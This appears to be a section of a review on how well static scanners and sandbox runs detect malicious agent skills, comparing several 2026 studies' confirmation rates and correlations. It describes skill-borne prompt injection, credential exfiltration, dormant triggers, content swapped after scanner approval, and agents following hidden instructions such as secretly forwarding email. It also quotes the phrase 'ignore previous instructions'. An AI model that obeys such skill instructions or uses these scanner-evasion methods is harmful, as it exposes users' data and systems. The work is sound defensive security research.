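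*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that single runs miss a lot. The tool first reads a skill's source for suspicious behaviour. It then designs a task that should trigger that behaviour, adds any decoy file or credential the behaviour needs, and runs the task with and without the skill. On three collections of harmful skills, the full tool caught between 94.7% and 99.5%. Without the source analysis to target the tasks, the runs caught only 2%, 8% and 4%. These untargeted runs raised no false alarms, but they rarely met the conditions that set off the harmful behaviour.

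These figures are close to the 3.6% of statically flagged skills that the run flagged for threat in the larger study. If all 303 of those skills were malicious, and one run had a 2% to 8% chance of exposing each of them, the run would be expected to flag between 6 and 24. It flagged 11, so the result is roughly what we would see if the static scanner were perfectly accurate and the runs were this insensitive. But if each run had a 50% chance of exposing a malicious skill, the 11 joint flags would suggest that only about 22 of the 303 were malicious, which would make the scanner a poor one. The cross-table can't distinguish between these two cases, or any in between.

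The two studies are only loosely comparable. Li and colleagues counted only completed harmful effects, and their system used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nearly all the recall figures for their reduced versions on two of the collections are multiples of 4%, which suggests that they tested about 25 harmful skills from each. If so, 8% and 4% represent two skills and one skill. Other sandbox tests have done far better without advance information about the attack. SkillDetonate, for example, caught most of the real malicious skills in its test. The low sensitivity may therefore be specific to this study's runs.

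Shallow runs could explain the skills that only static analysis flagged, but not those that only the run flagged. On exposure, there were 708 of the latter, or 42% of all the skills the run flagged.

### Whose behaviour was it?

Most skills had no control run, so some of those 708 flags may result from the agent's usual behavior. Pandey and colleagues point out that the judge based each flag on that skill's record, so the flagged event happened during that run. But this doesn't show that the skill caused it.

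Li and colleagues' system wrongly flagged an average of 3.24% of harmless skills on two collections when it compared each run with a matching run without the skill, and 10% when they removed that comparison. A similar problem in the larger study would affect its two tables differently. The run flagged 19% of the skills that had no static exposure finding, and the agent's habits could easily account for a sizeable share of those. For threat, it flagged only 0.55% of the skills that static analysis had passed. False alarms were clearly rare there, but with only 33 such flags, even a very low error rate could account for all of them.

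Requiring that an effect be completed made an even bigger difference. Without the step that checks for completion, the false-positive rate of Li and colleagues' system rose to 34.09%, because it counted attempted actions as violations. In the larger study, the judge only had to find a problem in the record. Counting attempts is reasonable in a sandbox without open internet access, but it means that a flag from a run in the larger study is a different outcome from a violation in Li and colleagues' study.

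The outcome also depends on which model runs the skill. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, gave three models the same 49 tasks, each with a skill that contradicted itself, for example because its documentation described something its code didn't do. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that ran the skills in the larger study, failed because it followed the mistake in 30% of runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3.6-35B and 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model read the skill in at least 93% of runs, so the differences didn't arise because some models ignored it. DeepSeek's model more often noticed the problem and worked around it.

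These were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, so the percentages don't apply to malicious skills. But an agent that follows bad instructions more readily will probably produce more harmful runs. The same 303 static threat flags might have coincided with many more runtime flags, or fewer, if a different agent had run the skills.

Measurement noise would weaken the correlation further. Of the 89 skills that Pandey and colleagues rescanned, 84% kept their verdict, but two went from benign to flagged. They estimate that about 98% of benign verdicts would stay the same. If the other 2% of the 5,971 benign skills changed, a second scan of the whole collection would flag about 120 skills that the first had passed, equal to more than a third of the 338 that the first scan flagged.

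The 84% applies to the overall verdict, and the paper doesn't give a separate figure for the run, so the correlations can't be corrected for noise. By Spearman's formula, a true exposure correlation of 0.4 would shrink to the observed 0.2 if both phases had a reliability of 0.5. That reliability is plausible for a single agent session but rather low for a model reading the same files twice. The true relationship could therefore be moderate, but it is unlikely to be very strong.

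Pandey and colleagues suggest running each skill in several sessions, or with inputs chosen to reach more of its code, to find out which explanation is right. If the first runs were too shallow, the phases should disagree less as the runs become more thorough. If the phases detect different problems, much of the disagreement should remain. Adding a control to every run would show how much of the disagreement comes from the agent.

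### The 140 skills that people read in full

To check for missed threats, Pandey and colleagues drew 140 skills at random from the 5,971 with benign verdicts and had people read every file in them. The readers worked independently and noted the lines behind each decision. A lead reviewer then checked every borderline case and every claim of a missed threat against the files, and rejected two plausible claims. In one, code that seemed to identify the user's device only generated a random number. In the other, a script that gave itself an administrator session already had administrator privileges.

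The upper limit of 2.1% on the miss rate comes from the sample size. If 2.1% of the skills labeled benign were threats, a random sample of 140 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.979¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that limit, the system would have missed about 125 threats, and even if all 338 flagged skills were real threats, it would have caught 73% of all threats. To lower the limit to 0.5%, or about 30 missed threats, people would have to read about 600 skills labeled benign and again find no threats.

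The check compares a model's reading of the files with a more careful human reading, so it could also miss harm that appears only when an agent runs the skill. For example, a sentence that looks harmless to a reader might lead an agent to delete the wrong folder. The check supports the benign threat verdicts, but it doesn't cover exposure and provides little evidence about whether those skills would behave well in a sandbox.

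The study also gives no precision figure, meaning the share of flagged skills that were really malicious. A separate review of 410 skills, 91 of them flagged, was meant to help with this, but it was unfinished when the paper appeared, and all 410 came from one marketplace. The study's procedure for correcting verdicts usually raises severity automatically but lowers it only after a person has reviewed the change. This is sensible for a security service, where missing a threat is worse than clearing a skill late, but it can leave too many skills flagged while reviews are unfinished.

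### Who can check the result

Three of the five researchers work at Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner. Pandey and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and say that no third party evaluated the scanner and that they had no outside set of correct answers to test it against. Because Metano Labs offers a two-phase scanner, it has an interest in finding that neither phase can replace the other. The conflict doesn't make the finding wrong, and the disclosed weaknesses of the runs don't make the product look good, but the conflict does make independent replication more important.

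Outsiders can't currently check the cross-tables. The company withholds the scan reports, the prompts and scoring rules, and the threat verdict for each skill, partly because wrongly naming a skill as malicious could harm its author. Researchers who ask may receive some of the totals behind the paper's figures and a list of anonymous skills with their marketplace and exposure score. The list doesn't name publishers or give separate results for the two phases, so it wouldn't show whether the 11 joint threat flags came from one publisher or 11.

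## What studies of flagged skills and score correlations found

Most researchers who have run marketplace skills ran only flagged ones, so their results show how often a flag is right but not what the scanner missed. Three studies from 2026 give very different answers even to the easier question:

| Study | Skills scanned | Flagged skills run | Confirmed | Share confirmed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
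| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 52% to 86% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 2,473 | 627 | 25% | 24% to 27% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 4,287 | 157 | 3.7% | 3.1% to 4.3% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that the skills are independent. The studies with the highest and lowest rates share four authors and took their skills from the same two marketplaces a month apart, so most of the gap between their rates must come from how they chose the skills, ran them and defined "confirmed".

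### Eighteen of 25

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of those they scanned. Nearly half of these had only low-severity findings, such as failing to specify which version of a package to install. For a small sandbox trial, they picked 25 skills that each had a high-severity finding, a confidence of at least 0.85 from the language model that classified it, and clear signs of accessing credentials or sending data out.

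Eighteen of the 25 skills did what static analysis had predicted. Four did something suspicious but inconclusive, such as trying and failing to connect to a server. The other three were legitimate security tools that read credentials for penetration testing. If the four inconclusive skills count as confirmed, the confirmation rate rises from 72% to 88%.

These 25 skills are 0.3% of those flagged, and the scanner was most certain about them. The researchers ran no medium- or low-severity skills, so the trial can't show whether higher-severity skills are more likely to misbehave.

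The definition of "confirmed" was also generous. It included successfully reading credentials and connecting to an outside address that the scanner had flagged, and the honest report uploader would do both. Liu and colleagues manually reviewed the 87 skills they considered riskiest and found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23 (26%). They had chosen those 87 in a similar way, requiring high severity, a confidence of at least 0.8 and findings in at least two categories, so the drop from 72% to 26% probably comes mostly from checking for intent instead of behaviour.

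The paper is also inconsistent about whether the trial took place. Its ethics section says the researchers did not run potentially malicious skills, and its discussion of limitations lists a trial of 20 to 30 skills as future work, but an appendix reports results for 25. The trial may have been a late addition, but the 72% figure is weak evidence until someone repeats it.

### 157 of 4,287

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues ran all 4,287 skills that matched at least one of 14 suspicious patterns. Some of these patterns also match harmless code, such as the report uploader's, so this group probably included a much larger share of harmless skills than the 25 in the earlier trial.

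During the runs, 762 candidates (18%) showed at least one suspicious sign, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed a skill only if both thought it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or about one in five, and most of the other 605 were harmless tools such as credential managers. Counting all 762 as confirmed would have raised the confirmation rate from 3.7% of candidates to 18%.

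One publisher accounts for 85 of the 157 confirmed skills. Each of the 85 impersonates a different brand, but all contain the same 26 lines, in which the publisher assures users that their credentials are safe while the skill downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The paper's labels suggest that all 85 came from skillsmp, the larger of the two marketplaces. The confirmation rate was 3.9% on skillsmp and 2.6% on skills.rest, but without these 85 skills the skillsmp rate would be 1.5%.

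The way the researchers ran the skills may also have lowered the rate. They called each skill's documented entry points with inputs written by GPT-5.2 and stopped after 60 seconds. The paper doesn't name an agent that read the instructions and acted on them. Of the problems the researchers labelled in the 157 confirmed skills, 84% were in SKILL.md, not in code. A test that only executes scripts can't trigger an attack like the one in an email skill that tells the agent to copy every message to an attacker and not to mention it.

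The two studies' results are much closer when confirmed skills are counted as a share of all skills scanned. The earlier study found clear malicious intent in 23 of 31,132 skills (0.07%), and the later one confirmed 157 of 98,380 as malicious (0.16%). Both figures are probably too low because neither study examined most of its skills closely. But they suggest that the gap between the 72% and 3.7% confirmation rates comes more from different choices about what to run and count than from different amounts of malware.

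### Were the other 4,130 harmless?

Liu and colleagues think the precision of their static filter is higher than 3.7%, the share of its candidates that they confirmed in the sandbox. Two researchers read 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and classified 93.2% as dormant malware, meaning that the skill contained a harmful action whose conditions the sandbox didn't meet. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks that needed a second session to take effect.

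Scaling this up to all 4,130 would give about 3,850 dormant malicious skills and 78 that needed a second session. Together with the 157 confirmed skills, they would make up 95% of the candidates. The static filter's precision could therefore be 3.7% if harm has to occur in a run, or 95% if a reader only has to find it in the files.

Dormant attacks do exist. One skill in the study, Stealth Ops, downloads a second program only when it runs with administrator rights, on a company's live server and outside office hours. An ordinary test container is unlikely to meet all three conditions.

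But the 95% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If most of the 605 skills that showed a suspicious sign but weren't confirmed as malicious were harmless, then at least 303 of the 4,130 skills were harmless. The 4.9% from the reading implies only about 200 harmless skills. The paper also puts the precision of Cisco's static scanner at 1.1% at most, counting only the 157 confirmed skills as malicious. If the marketplaces held thousands more malicious skills, the scanner's precision could have been far higher.

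The static filter's true precision is therefore unknown. Researchers could narrow the range by running a random sample of the supposedly dormant skills under the conditions that each one's code checks for. If the harmful action occurred in most of them, that would suggest the filter's precision is far higher than 3.7%.

### Twelve discarded skills

The same study includes a small test of skills that the scanner had not flagged. Liu and colleagues needed 150 harmless skills to measure the accuracy of the whole procedure, so they drew them at random from the 94,093 without a static flag. Two researchers read each skill and ran it in the sandbox. They disagreed about 12 and replaced them.

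Those 12 skills were the most informative in the sample about what the scanner misses. If even one of the roughly 162 skills examined was malicious, scaling up would give about 580 malicious skills among those the scanner had passed, nearly four times the 157 that the study confirmed, though an estimate from one case is extremely uncertain. The paper doesn't explain the disagreements, which may have been about harmless but risky code.

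In the resulting test, the static filter and sandbox together had a precision of 99.6%. However, the 150 malicious skills came from the 157 the procedure had already confirmed, and the 150 harmless ones came from skills the static filter had already passed. The test left out the hard cases, which are harmless skills that look suspicious, so the 99.6% is little evidence of how the procedure would do on a new set of flagged skills.

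### Following data from the instructions into the code

The static analysis in *From Instructions to Exploits* is more selective about what it flags. Its tool, SCS, uses a language model to translate the instructions in SKILL.md into simple program statements, then connects those statements to the code in the skill's scripts. It then applies fixed rules to determine where data comes from, how sensitive it is and where it goes.

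One example is a skill for making presentations. Its instructions include running a backup script after editing an existing presentation, and the script uploads the file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine by itself, and many legitimate scripts upload files, but SCS can flag the skill because it connects the instruction to the upload. A sandbox test could easily miss the upload if the tester asked for a new presentation, because an agent following the instructions would run the script only after an edit.

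The researchers scanned 66,157 ClawHub skills from April 2026, ran all 2,473 that SCS flagged, and confirmed 627 (25%) as malicious. Reviewers made the final decision by looking at the static findings and the runtime records together, using the runs only as supporting evidence. The share of flagged skills that did something harmful when run could therefore be lower than 25%.

Most of the difference between this rate and the 3.7% in *Do Not Mention This to the User* could come from a few prolific attackers. Two publishers released 552 of the 627 confirmed skills. Without those 552, reviewers confirmed 75 of the remaining 1,921 flagged skills, or 3.9%. The rate for other publishers would be slightly higher if some of the 1,921 also came from these two. Excluding the brand impersonator's confirmed skills from the other study lowers its rate from 3.7% to 1.7%.

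The skills from the two publishers had disappeared from the registry by 15 July. An unchanged scanner's precision can therefore fall sharply within three months when a marketplace removes its most obvious malware.

The paper also shows how poorly results from a test collection carry over to a marketplace. On 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, SCS's precision averaged 80% across five language models. The reported figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the benign skills on average, and 12% with the model that raised the fewest false alarms. On ClawHub, it flagged only 3.7% of all skills, including the malicious ones. The benign test skills, some of them among the most installed on ClawHub, must have been much more likely to look suspicious than ordinary skills. The test therefore overstated the false-positive rate to expect on ClawHub, but it still overstated precision because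 half the test skills were malicious.

### A sandbox for known malware

*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* starts with 78 skills already known to be malicious and 22 harmless ones. A language model read them all and marked every malicious skill as at least suspicious, but none of the harmless ones. After sandbox runs, the researchers raised six of the 78 from "suspicious" to "malicious".

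Six confirmed skills out of 78 is 7.7%, but many of the 78 were probably never run, because a skill also needed a flag from a marketplace scanner, such as VirusTotal or ClawHub's own ClawScan, to enter the sandbox. ClawScan flagged 29 of the malicious skills and VirusTotal flagged 15. If the researchers used only these two scanners, between 31 and 44 skills qualified, depending on how much the flags overlapped, and the confirmation rate would be between 14% and 19%.

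Even this assumes that every qualifying skill was run. The paper attributes its 261,891 lines of logs to the whole sandbox stage in one place and to tasks involving only four skills in another. If all the logs came from those four skills, they can't support all six malicious verdicts.

The share of skills judged vulnerable also depended on the reader, ranging from 35% to 95% across the four language models the researchers tried. A different reader could therefore have sent a very different set of skills to the sandbox.

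Some of the harm came from the testers' own prompts, which included hostile requests as well as ordinary ones. In a hostile session with a skill for the social network Xiaohongshu, the agent replaced the skill's instructions with text from the hostile prompt and scheduled ten jobs to repeat every minute. This shows that the agent and skill together were easy to manipulate. But GPT-3.5-turbo, the old model that ran the skill, might have done much the same without the skill, and the paper reports no control run to rule that out.

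Failed runs can also look successful. Another skill, browser-use, needed a program that wasn't installed, but the software reported success for all ten tasks. A researcher who relied on those reports would record all ten runs as well-behaved, even though the skill hadn't worked in any of them.

In one case, static warnings clearly predicted the agent's actions. VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner had both flagged a skill called update, whose stated purpose is to check for new versions of other skills. The researchers ran it with a Claude Sonnet model and asked only for a version check. The agent tried to install an unrelated trading program and failed only because it lacked administrator rights. The blocked attempt should still count as misbehaviour, because the agent did not refuse.

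### Does a higher score mean more confirmed harm?

If static scores rank skills by risk, skills with higher scores should misbehave more often. The same study allows a rough check because it reports the average static severity of each attack type on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Type of attack | Skills | Average severity | Flagged by ClawScan | Flagged by VirusTotal | Raised to "malicious" |
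|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 9 | 4.54 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Command injection | 27 | 4.16 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Privilege abuse | 4 | 4.08 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 19 | 3.57 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe file operations | 10 | 2.62 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 2.30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data exposure | 5 | 1.84 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

All six confirmed skills belong to the two types with the highest average severity. If severity made no difference and all 78 skills had been run, the probability of this would be about 0.8%.

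However, the sandbox's entry rule explains part of the pattern. Neither scanner flagged 16 of the 19 prompt injection skills, so those 16 may never have had a chance to be confirmed. Among skills that at least one scanner flagged, the probability is between about 0.6% and 5%, depending on how much the flags overlap. This hints that severity predicts harm, but it is based on six skills and a comparison chosen after seeing the results. The comparison also uses averages for each type of attack, so it doesn't show whether severity can rank individual skills of the same type.

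Measuring how badly a skill behaves is also difficult. The researchers counted about 45,400 harmful events in their logs, 96% of which were privilege abuse or supply-chain events. None of the skills in those two groups was raised to "malicious". One reason may be that agents repeat actions. In one session, the agent kept trying to install packages after the user had disconnected, and every attempt failed. A harm score that counted each attempt would rank this session above a single successful password theft.

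In Liu and colleagues' 157 confirmed skills, 71% of the findings in the simplest attacks were high or critical severity, compared with 60% in the most advanced ones. The advanced skills averaged 7.3 findings, compared with 2.8 for the simplest, because they added milder techniques to hide or support the attack. A score based on average severity would therefore rank the advanced attacks lower, while one that adds up points, as SkillSpector's does, would probably rank them higher.

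This comparison shows that two scores built from the same findings can rank the same malicious skills in opposite orders, in which case at least one score ranks them wrongly by harm. The comparison is limited because the researchers used the number of techniques to decide which attacks were advanced, and an advanced attack isn't necessarily more harmful.

### Document quality and usefulness

For 62 skills, *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, by NVIDIA's researchers, compares two graded scores from reading a skill's documents with how much the skill improved an agent's graded results when run. The correlations were −0.018 and −0.027, so neither score had any visible relationship with the improvement.

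With 62 skills, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations extend about 0.25 in each direction. The results rule out a strong relationship, but a study of this size could easily miss a weak one. It has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.35 or larger.

These scores rated quality, and the researchers compared them with benefit. The relationship between security risk scores and harm could be very different. A clear and complete skill may bring no benefit because the model can already do the task without it. A dangerous skill may be badly written except for one precise instruction to upload a file. A scanner that finds this instruction could predict the upload even if no reader can predict how useful the rest of the skill will be.

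Better documents didn't produce better results in this sample, which still matters to anyone who judges skills by reading them. Security scores could also fail to predict how skills behave, so developers need to test the scores against actual behavior.

### The missing correlation

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have correlated a graded static security score with graded runtime harm in an unselected sample of skills. Pandey and colleagues came closest in their study of 6,309 skills. They had static and runtime threat scores for almost every skill but published only how many crossed a threshold.

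Pandey and colleagues could therefore calculate the missing correlation without running another skill. They could also report the share of skills flagged in the runs for each band of static scores, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.9 to 1. If that share rose steadily with the score, the score would help testers decide which skills to test first, even though most skills above the threshold had clean runs. The result would still depend on one session per skill with a single agent, so it would be best to start repeating runs in the highest-scoring bands.

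## Why the score and the behaviour disagree

A skill with a low static score can do damage when an agent runs it, and a skill with a high score can run without incident. Both kinds of mismatch weaken the correlation between score and behaviour, but they have different causes. Some could be fixed by improving the scanner and others by improving the sandbox run, though a few would remain even if both were excellent.

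### Ordinary commands on the wrong target

Scanners work best when an attack leaves unusual traces in the files. Chen and colleagues built malicious skills with 16 types of attack and counted how many reached SkillsMetric's warning line of 25. Six of the types show the range (the counts and intervals are calculated from the published rates):

| Type of attack | Skills | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
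|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 28 | 26 | 93% | 77% to 98% |
| Persistence backdoor | 11 | 7 | 64% | 35% to 85% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 5 | 42% | 19% to 68% |
| Remote script | 29 | 8 | 28% | 15% to 46% |
| Environment manipulation | 9 | 2 | 22% | 6% to 55% |
| Host destruction | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 26% |

The samples are small, so most of these rates are rough. The rate for prompt injection (text written to manipulate the agent) could be anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds. But the gap between data exfiltration and host destruction is much too large to be due to chance.

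Host destruction means deleting the user's files or corrupting their permissions. The attacks in this test used commands that honest programs use every day, such as this one, which deletes a folder and everything in it:

```python
shutil.rmtree(TARGET)
```

The line is routine cleanup if `TARGET` is a folder of temporary files, but it destroys the user's work if `TARGET` is their projects folder. None of SkillsMetric's five stages responds to it, because the script sends no data off the computer, imports nothing unusual and encodes nothing. Deletion is also so common in legitimate skills that a rule against it would raise far too many false alarms.

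An evaluator can attribute the disagreement to a command's target when the runtime record shows a harmful change and many harmless skills contain the same command with a different target. A better scanner could catch some of these cases by comparing the target with the skill's purpose, since a text formatter shouldn't need to delete a projects folder. The scanner can't make that comparison when the target comes from the user's request or from a file that exists only on the user's computer. A sandbox run can still reveal the harm in those cases, as long as the testers have put files in the location the command targets and are recording changes to them.

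### Harm written as instructions

The five prompt injection skills that SkillsMetric flagged had blocks of code in their text, and the pattern search matched that code. The manipulative sentences added nothing to the score.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills and traced each miss to its cause. Using only fixed rules, the scanners missed malicious skills 1,935 times, counting each scanner separately. In 482 of these misses (25%), the harm was in plain-language instructions that contained no command for a rule to match. In another 1,120 (58%), the scanner either had no rule for the behaviour or had one that didn't recognise this version of it.

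A language model that reads the instructions can remove much of the first problem. In one collection where most attacks were written in plain language, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills with rules alone and 96.8% when a language model was added. Disguising a malicious skill makes both problems worse. Ji and colleagues found that disguised skills got past most of the eight scanners they tested.

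If the runtime record shows the agent doing harm with its own tools, without running any of the skill's scripts, that is a sign that an instruction in SKILL.md caused the harm. The evaluator can then look for that instruction. A more thorough run helps only if the agent is willing to follow it.

### Findings that don't count

A scanner can find an attack and still give the skill a low score. After excluding skills they considered mislabelled, Yang and colleagues examined 1,197 misses by scanners that used a language model. In 934 of these misses (78%), the scanner had found the attack at some stage but rated its severity too low or dismissed it in a later review.

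Scanners dismissed some attacks for poor reasons. The scanner skill-vetter, itself a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review, let 92 attacks through because the skill folders contained no code to carry them out. But an agent can follow a harmful instruction without such code. Another scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, detected that a financial skill told the agent to bias company valuations, but classified this as a compliance issue outside its scope.

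To recognise this cause, the evaluator has to read the scanner's full list of findings, including those from its intermediate stages, and not just the score. A better scoring method would help, but simply raising the severity of weak findings would cause more false alarms. For example, one rule about undeclared network access fired on 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. If 1% of a marketplace's skills were malicious, fewer than 2% of the skills flagged by that rule would be malicious.

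Yang and colleagues also rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to correct the errors they had found. In nine comparisons on skills they had not used before, the average number of missed attacks fell in six and rose in three. So better instructions remove some of these misses, but the benefit depends on the model and the skills.

### Content that changes after the review

A skill can direct an agent to a web page or a software package outside its folder. A scanner can read the link, but the content behind it can change after the scan. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security firm AIR got a harmless test skill past every scanner it tried, changed the content behind a link in the skill after approval, and by its own account reached about 26,000 agents.

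A skill can become dangerous without any change to its own files if someone other than its author takes over a dependency, meaning outside software or another resource that the skill relies on. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of their 6,309 skills declared a dependency. Of those, 2,830 (99%) had at least one dependency without a fixed version, so the user may receive a newer release than the reviewer did. For 75 skills, a dependency came from a host that the researchers considered prone to takeover.

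This cause shows up when a skill behaves differently from an earlier run even though the files, the score, the agent and the task are the same. If the testers saved everything the skill downloaded in both runs, they can compare the copies and see what changed.

A better scanner or sandbox run would not remove this cause, because both examine the content as it was on the day of the test. Someone would have to repeat the tests after every change or restrict the skill to the reviewed copies.

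### Conditions that exist only at runtime

Some attacks depend on the user's request, the files and accounts on the computer, or the agent. *AgentTrap*, from May 2026, tests such attacks with 141 tasks. In each, a user asks the agent to do an ordinary job, such as editing a presentation or summarising a document, and the agent has a skill installed for it. The skill is malicious in 91 tasks and benign in the other 50.

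Ten of the malicious tasks use real ClawHub skills that were malicious or unsafe and had many downloads. For the other 81, the researchers planted attacks in popular benign skills. They spread the attacks over 16 kinds of harm, so the results don't reflect how common each kind is on a marketplace.

An attack may be in the instructions, a script, the text a script prints, a template, or settings that last into later sessions. In some tasks, the harm appears only when the agent combines several of these. The researchers replaced dangerous destinations with harmless ones and decided in advance what evidence would show that each attack succeeded.

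The researchers also gave the skill folders to several static scanners. The strongest scanner from outside the project, based on the one in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, flagged 50 of the 91 malicious tasks and 4 of the 50 benign ones. Cisco's scanner, using rules alone, flagged 26 malicious tasks, and VirusTotal flagged none. The project's own scanner flagged 80 malicious tasks and 2 benign ones. It uses GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with a prompt based partly on the researchers' analysis of plausible attacks. Since they also designed most of the attacks in the test, the scanner might do worse on attacks designed by others.

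The researchers then ran the tasks with eight models. In the "plain" setup, the model had only a few basic tools. In the other setup, it worked inside a full agent product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Some of the results for the 91 malicious tasks were:

| Model and setup | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | Quiet run | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
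| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku, plain | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6, plain | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

"Quiet run" covers two of the study's categories: attacks that were never triggered and runs with no evidence of an attack. Haiku's results don't show that Claude Code made it far more vulnerable, because more than half of its plain runs were inconclusive.

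These totals show that the same static flags can miss attacks that succeed with one model and flag tasks where attacks fail with another. The best outside scanner flagged 50 tasks, and both models below used the same skills. With Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 75 attacks succeeded, so at least 25 succeeded through skills that the scanner had passed. With Sonnet in the plain setup, only 17 attacks succeeded, so at least 33 of the flagged tasks ended without a successful attack.

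No scanner can remove this disagreement by reading the files more carefully, because the files don't determine which agent will load them. A sandbox run can account for the agent, but only the one the testers use. Testers can check whether the agent or its permissions are the cause by repeating the run with a different agent or different permissions. If the harm occurs in only some runs while the files and the task stay the same, it depends on something outside the skill. For example, an attack that edits project files will fail wherever the agent has only read access.

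The user's settings might matter too. When the researchers gave Sonnet the standing instructions and saved memory of an imaginary solo developer, it blocked 52 attacks in Claude Code, down from 56, but the number of successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31. *AgentTrap* presents this as evidence that such settings affect safety, but differences this small could easily be normal variation between runs.

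### Security tools and quoted attacks

In the opposite mismatch, a skill scores high but runs harmlessly. SkillsMetric's highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools such as antivirus scanners, so even its highest scores were not reliable signs of malicious intent.

The number of these flags that are errors depends on how the reviewer defines an error. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a scan of about 135,000 skills in which a small language model picked out passages for a larger one to judge. Two of the researchers read 359 of the flagged skills in full. They classified 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive or dual-use security tools, and 27 as false alarms, and couldn't agree on the other 121.

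The published precision of 83% excludes both the security tools and the disputed skills. Precision falls to 55% if the security tools count as false alarms, and to 36% if all the disputed skills do too.

A scanner can also flag a warning about an attack as if it were an attack. Several of the 27 false alarms were skills that warn users about malware, and others were test files with fake credentials. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports a similar result from Workloft, which runs its own group of AI agents. Alfred and Bob ran SkillSpector without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, and it produced 276 findings of high or critical severity.

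They read all 276 findings and saw nothing malicious. Seven were accurate, including four about older skills with instructions for the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 (97.5%) were false alarms triggered by documentation, test files, uninstall instructions, and skills that quote "ignore previous instructions" as an example of text the agent should not obey. The total excludes another 5,174 high-severity findings, all from one rule that fired on every package bundled with two plugins.

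Workloft reported this small check about itself, and nobody outside has confirmed it. Workloft had written some of the skills and already installed others, so they were unlikely to include malicious ones. The check shows how a rule-based scanner behaves on a fairly trustworthy collection, where almost any alarm will be false.

An evaluator can identify a quoted attack by finding the flagged line and checking whether the skill's instructions direct the agent to carry it out. A better scanner can avoid many of these errors. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a detector that uses rules to find suspicious content and a language model to judge it. The detector raised an average of 17 false alarms on 1,500 harmless files, and about 13 of the 17 involved encoded text, typically in code examples and technical documentation.

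Security tools are harder to assess because neither a sandbox run nor a better scanner can establish how people will use them. A run against a practice target can show that a tool does what its documentation describes.

### Honest use of credentials

The report uploader is a typical false alarm. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led scanners to block benign skills. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local data, and nearly half of that group involved normal contact with an online service. One scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sent its access key to the service that had issued the key.

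*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of research skills, reports the same systematic error when a skill reads its own key and calls its own service. But the library's maintainers found that one warning from a similar rule was genuine and fixed the problem. They would have missed it if they had set the scanner to ignore every warning about data leaving the computer.

In these cases, the runtime record shows the skill taking the flagged action and sending the data to the service named in its documentation. A longer run adds nothing because the first one already reached the action. Giving the scanner a list of the destinations each skill is supposed to use would help. The finding is a false alarm as evidence of a threat, but it may be correct as a measure of exposure, because someone who took over the service would receive the data.

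Other flags point to weaknesses that somebody else could exploit. *SkillSecurer* (2026) presents a scanner, BluePatcher, which flagged 45 of 130 probably benign skills and produced 87 findings. A majority of the reviewers judged 74 of these to be real weaknesses, although none looked like a deliberate attack. An ordinary sandbox run would probably show nothing wrong with these skills, because nobody is trying to exploit them. To test such a finding, the evaluator has to supply hostile input.

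Yang and colleagues found far fewer real weaknesses. They examined 522 findings of potentially exploitable code, and an attacker could control the input in only about 1% of them. The two studies used different scanners and skills, and probably different standards for what counts as a weakness. Nobody yet knows how many alarms about harmless-looking skills are wrong.

### Code that nothing calls

Agents use only part of a skill's folder, so a scanner may flag code that never runs, such as an upload function that a script no longer calls.

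Some analysers accept this kind of error on purpose. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) explains that a "sound" analyser, designed never to miss a behaviour, also allows for behaviours that don't occur when the code runs. Suppose a script uploads a file only on Windows, but an earlier line stops the script on Windows. An analyser that doesn't connect the two lines will report an upload that can never happen.

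The evaluator can check whether SKILL.md, another script, or a command that the agent's software runs automatically leads to the flagged code. If none of them does, the score overstates what the skill does in normal use. A scanner that traces these connections would prevent much of this overstatement.

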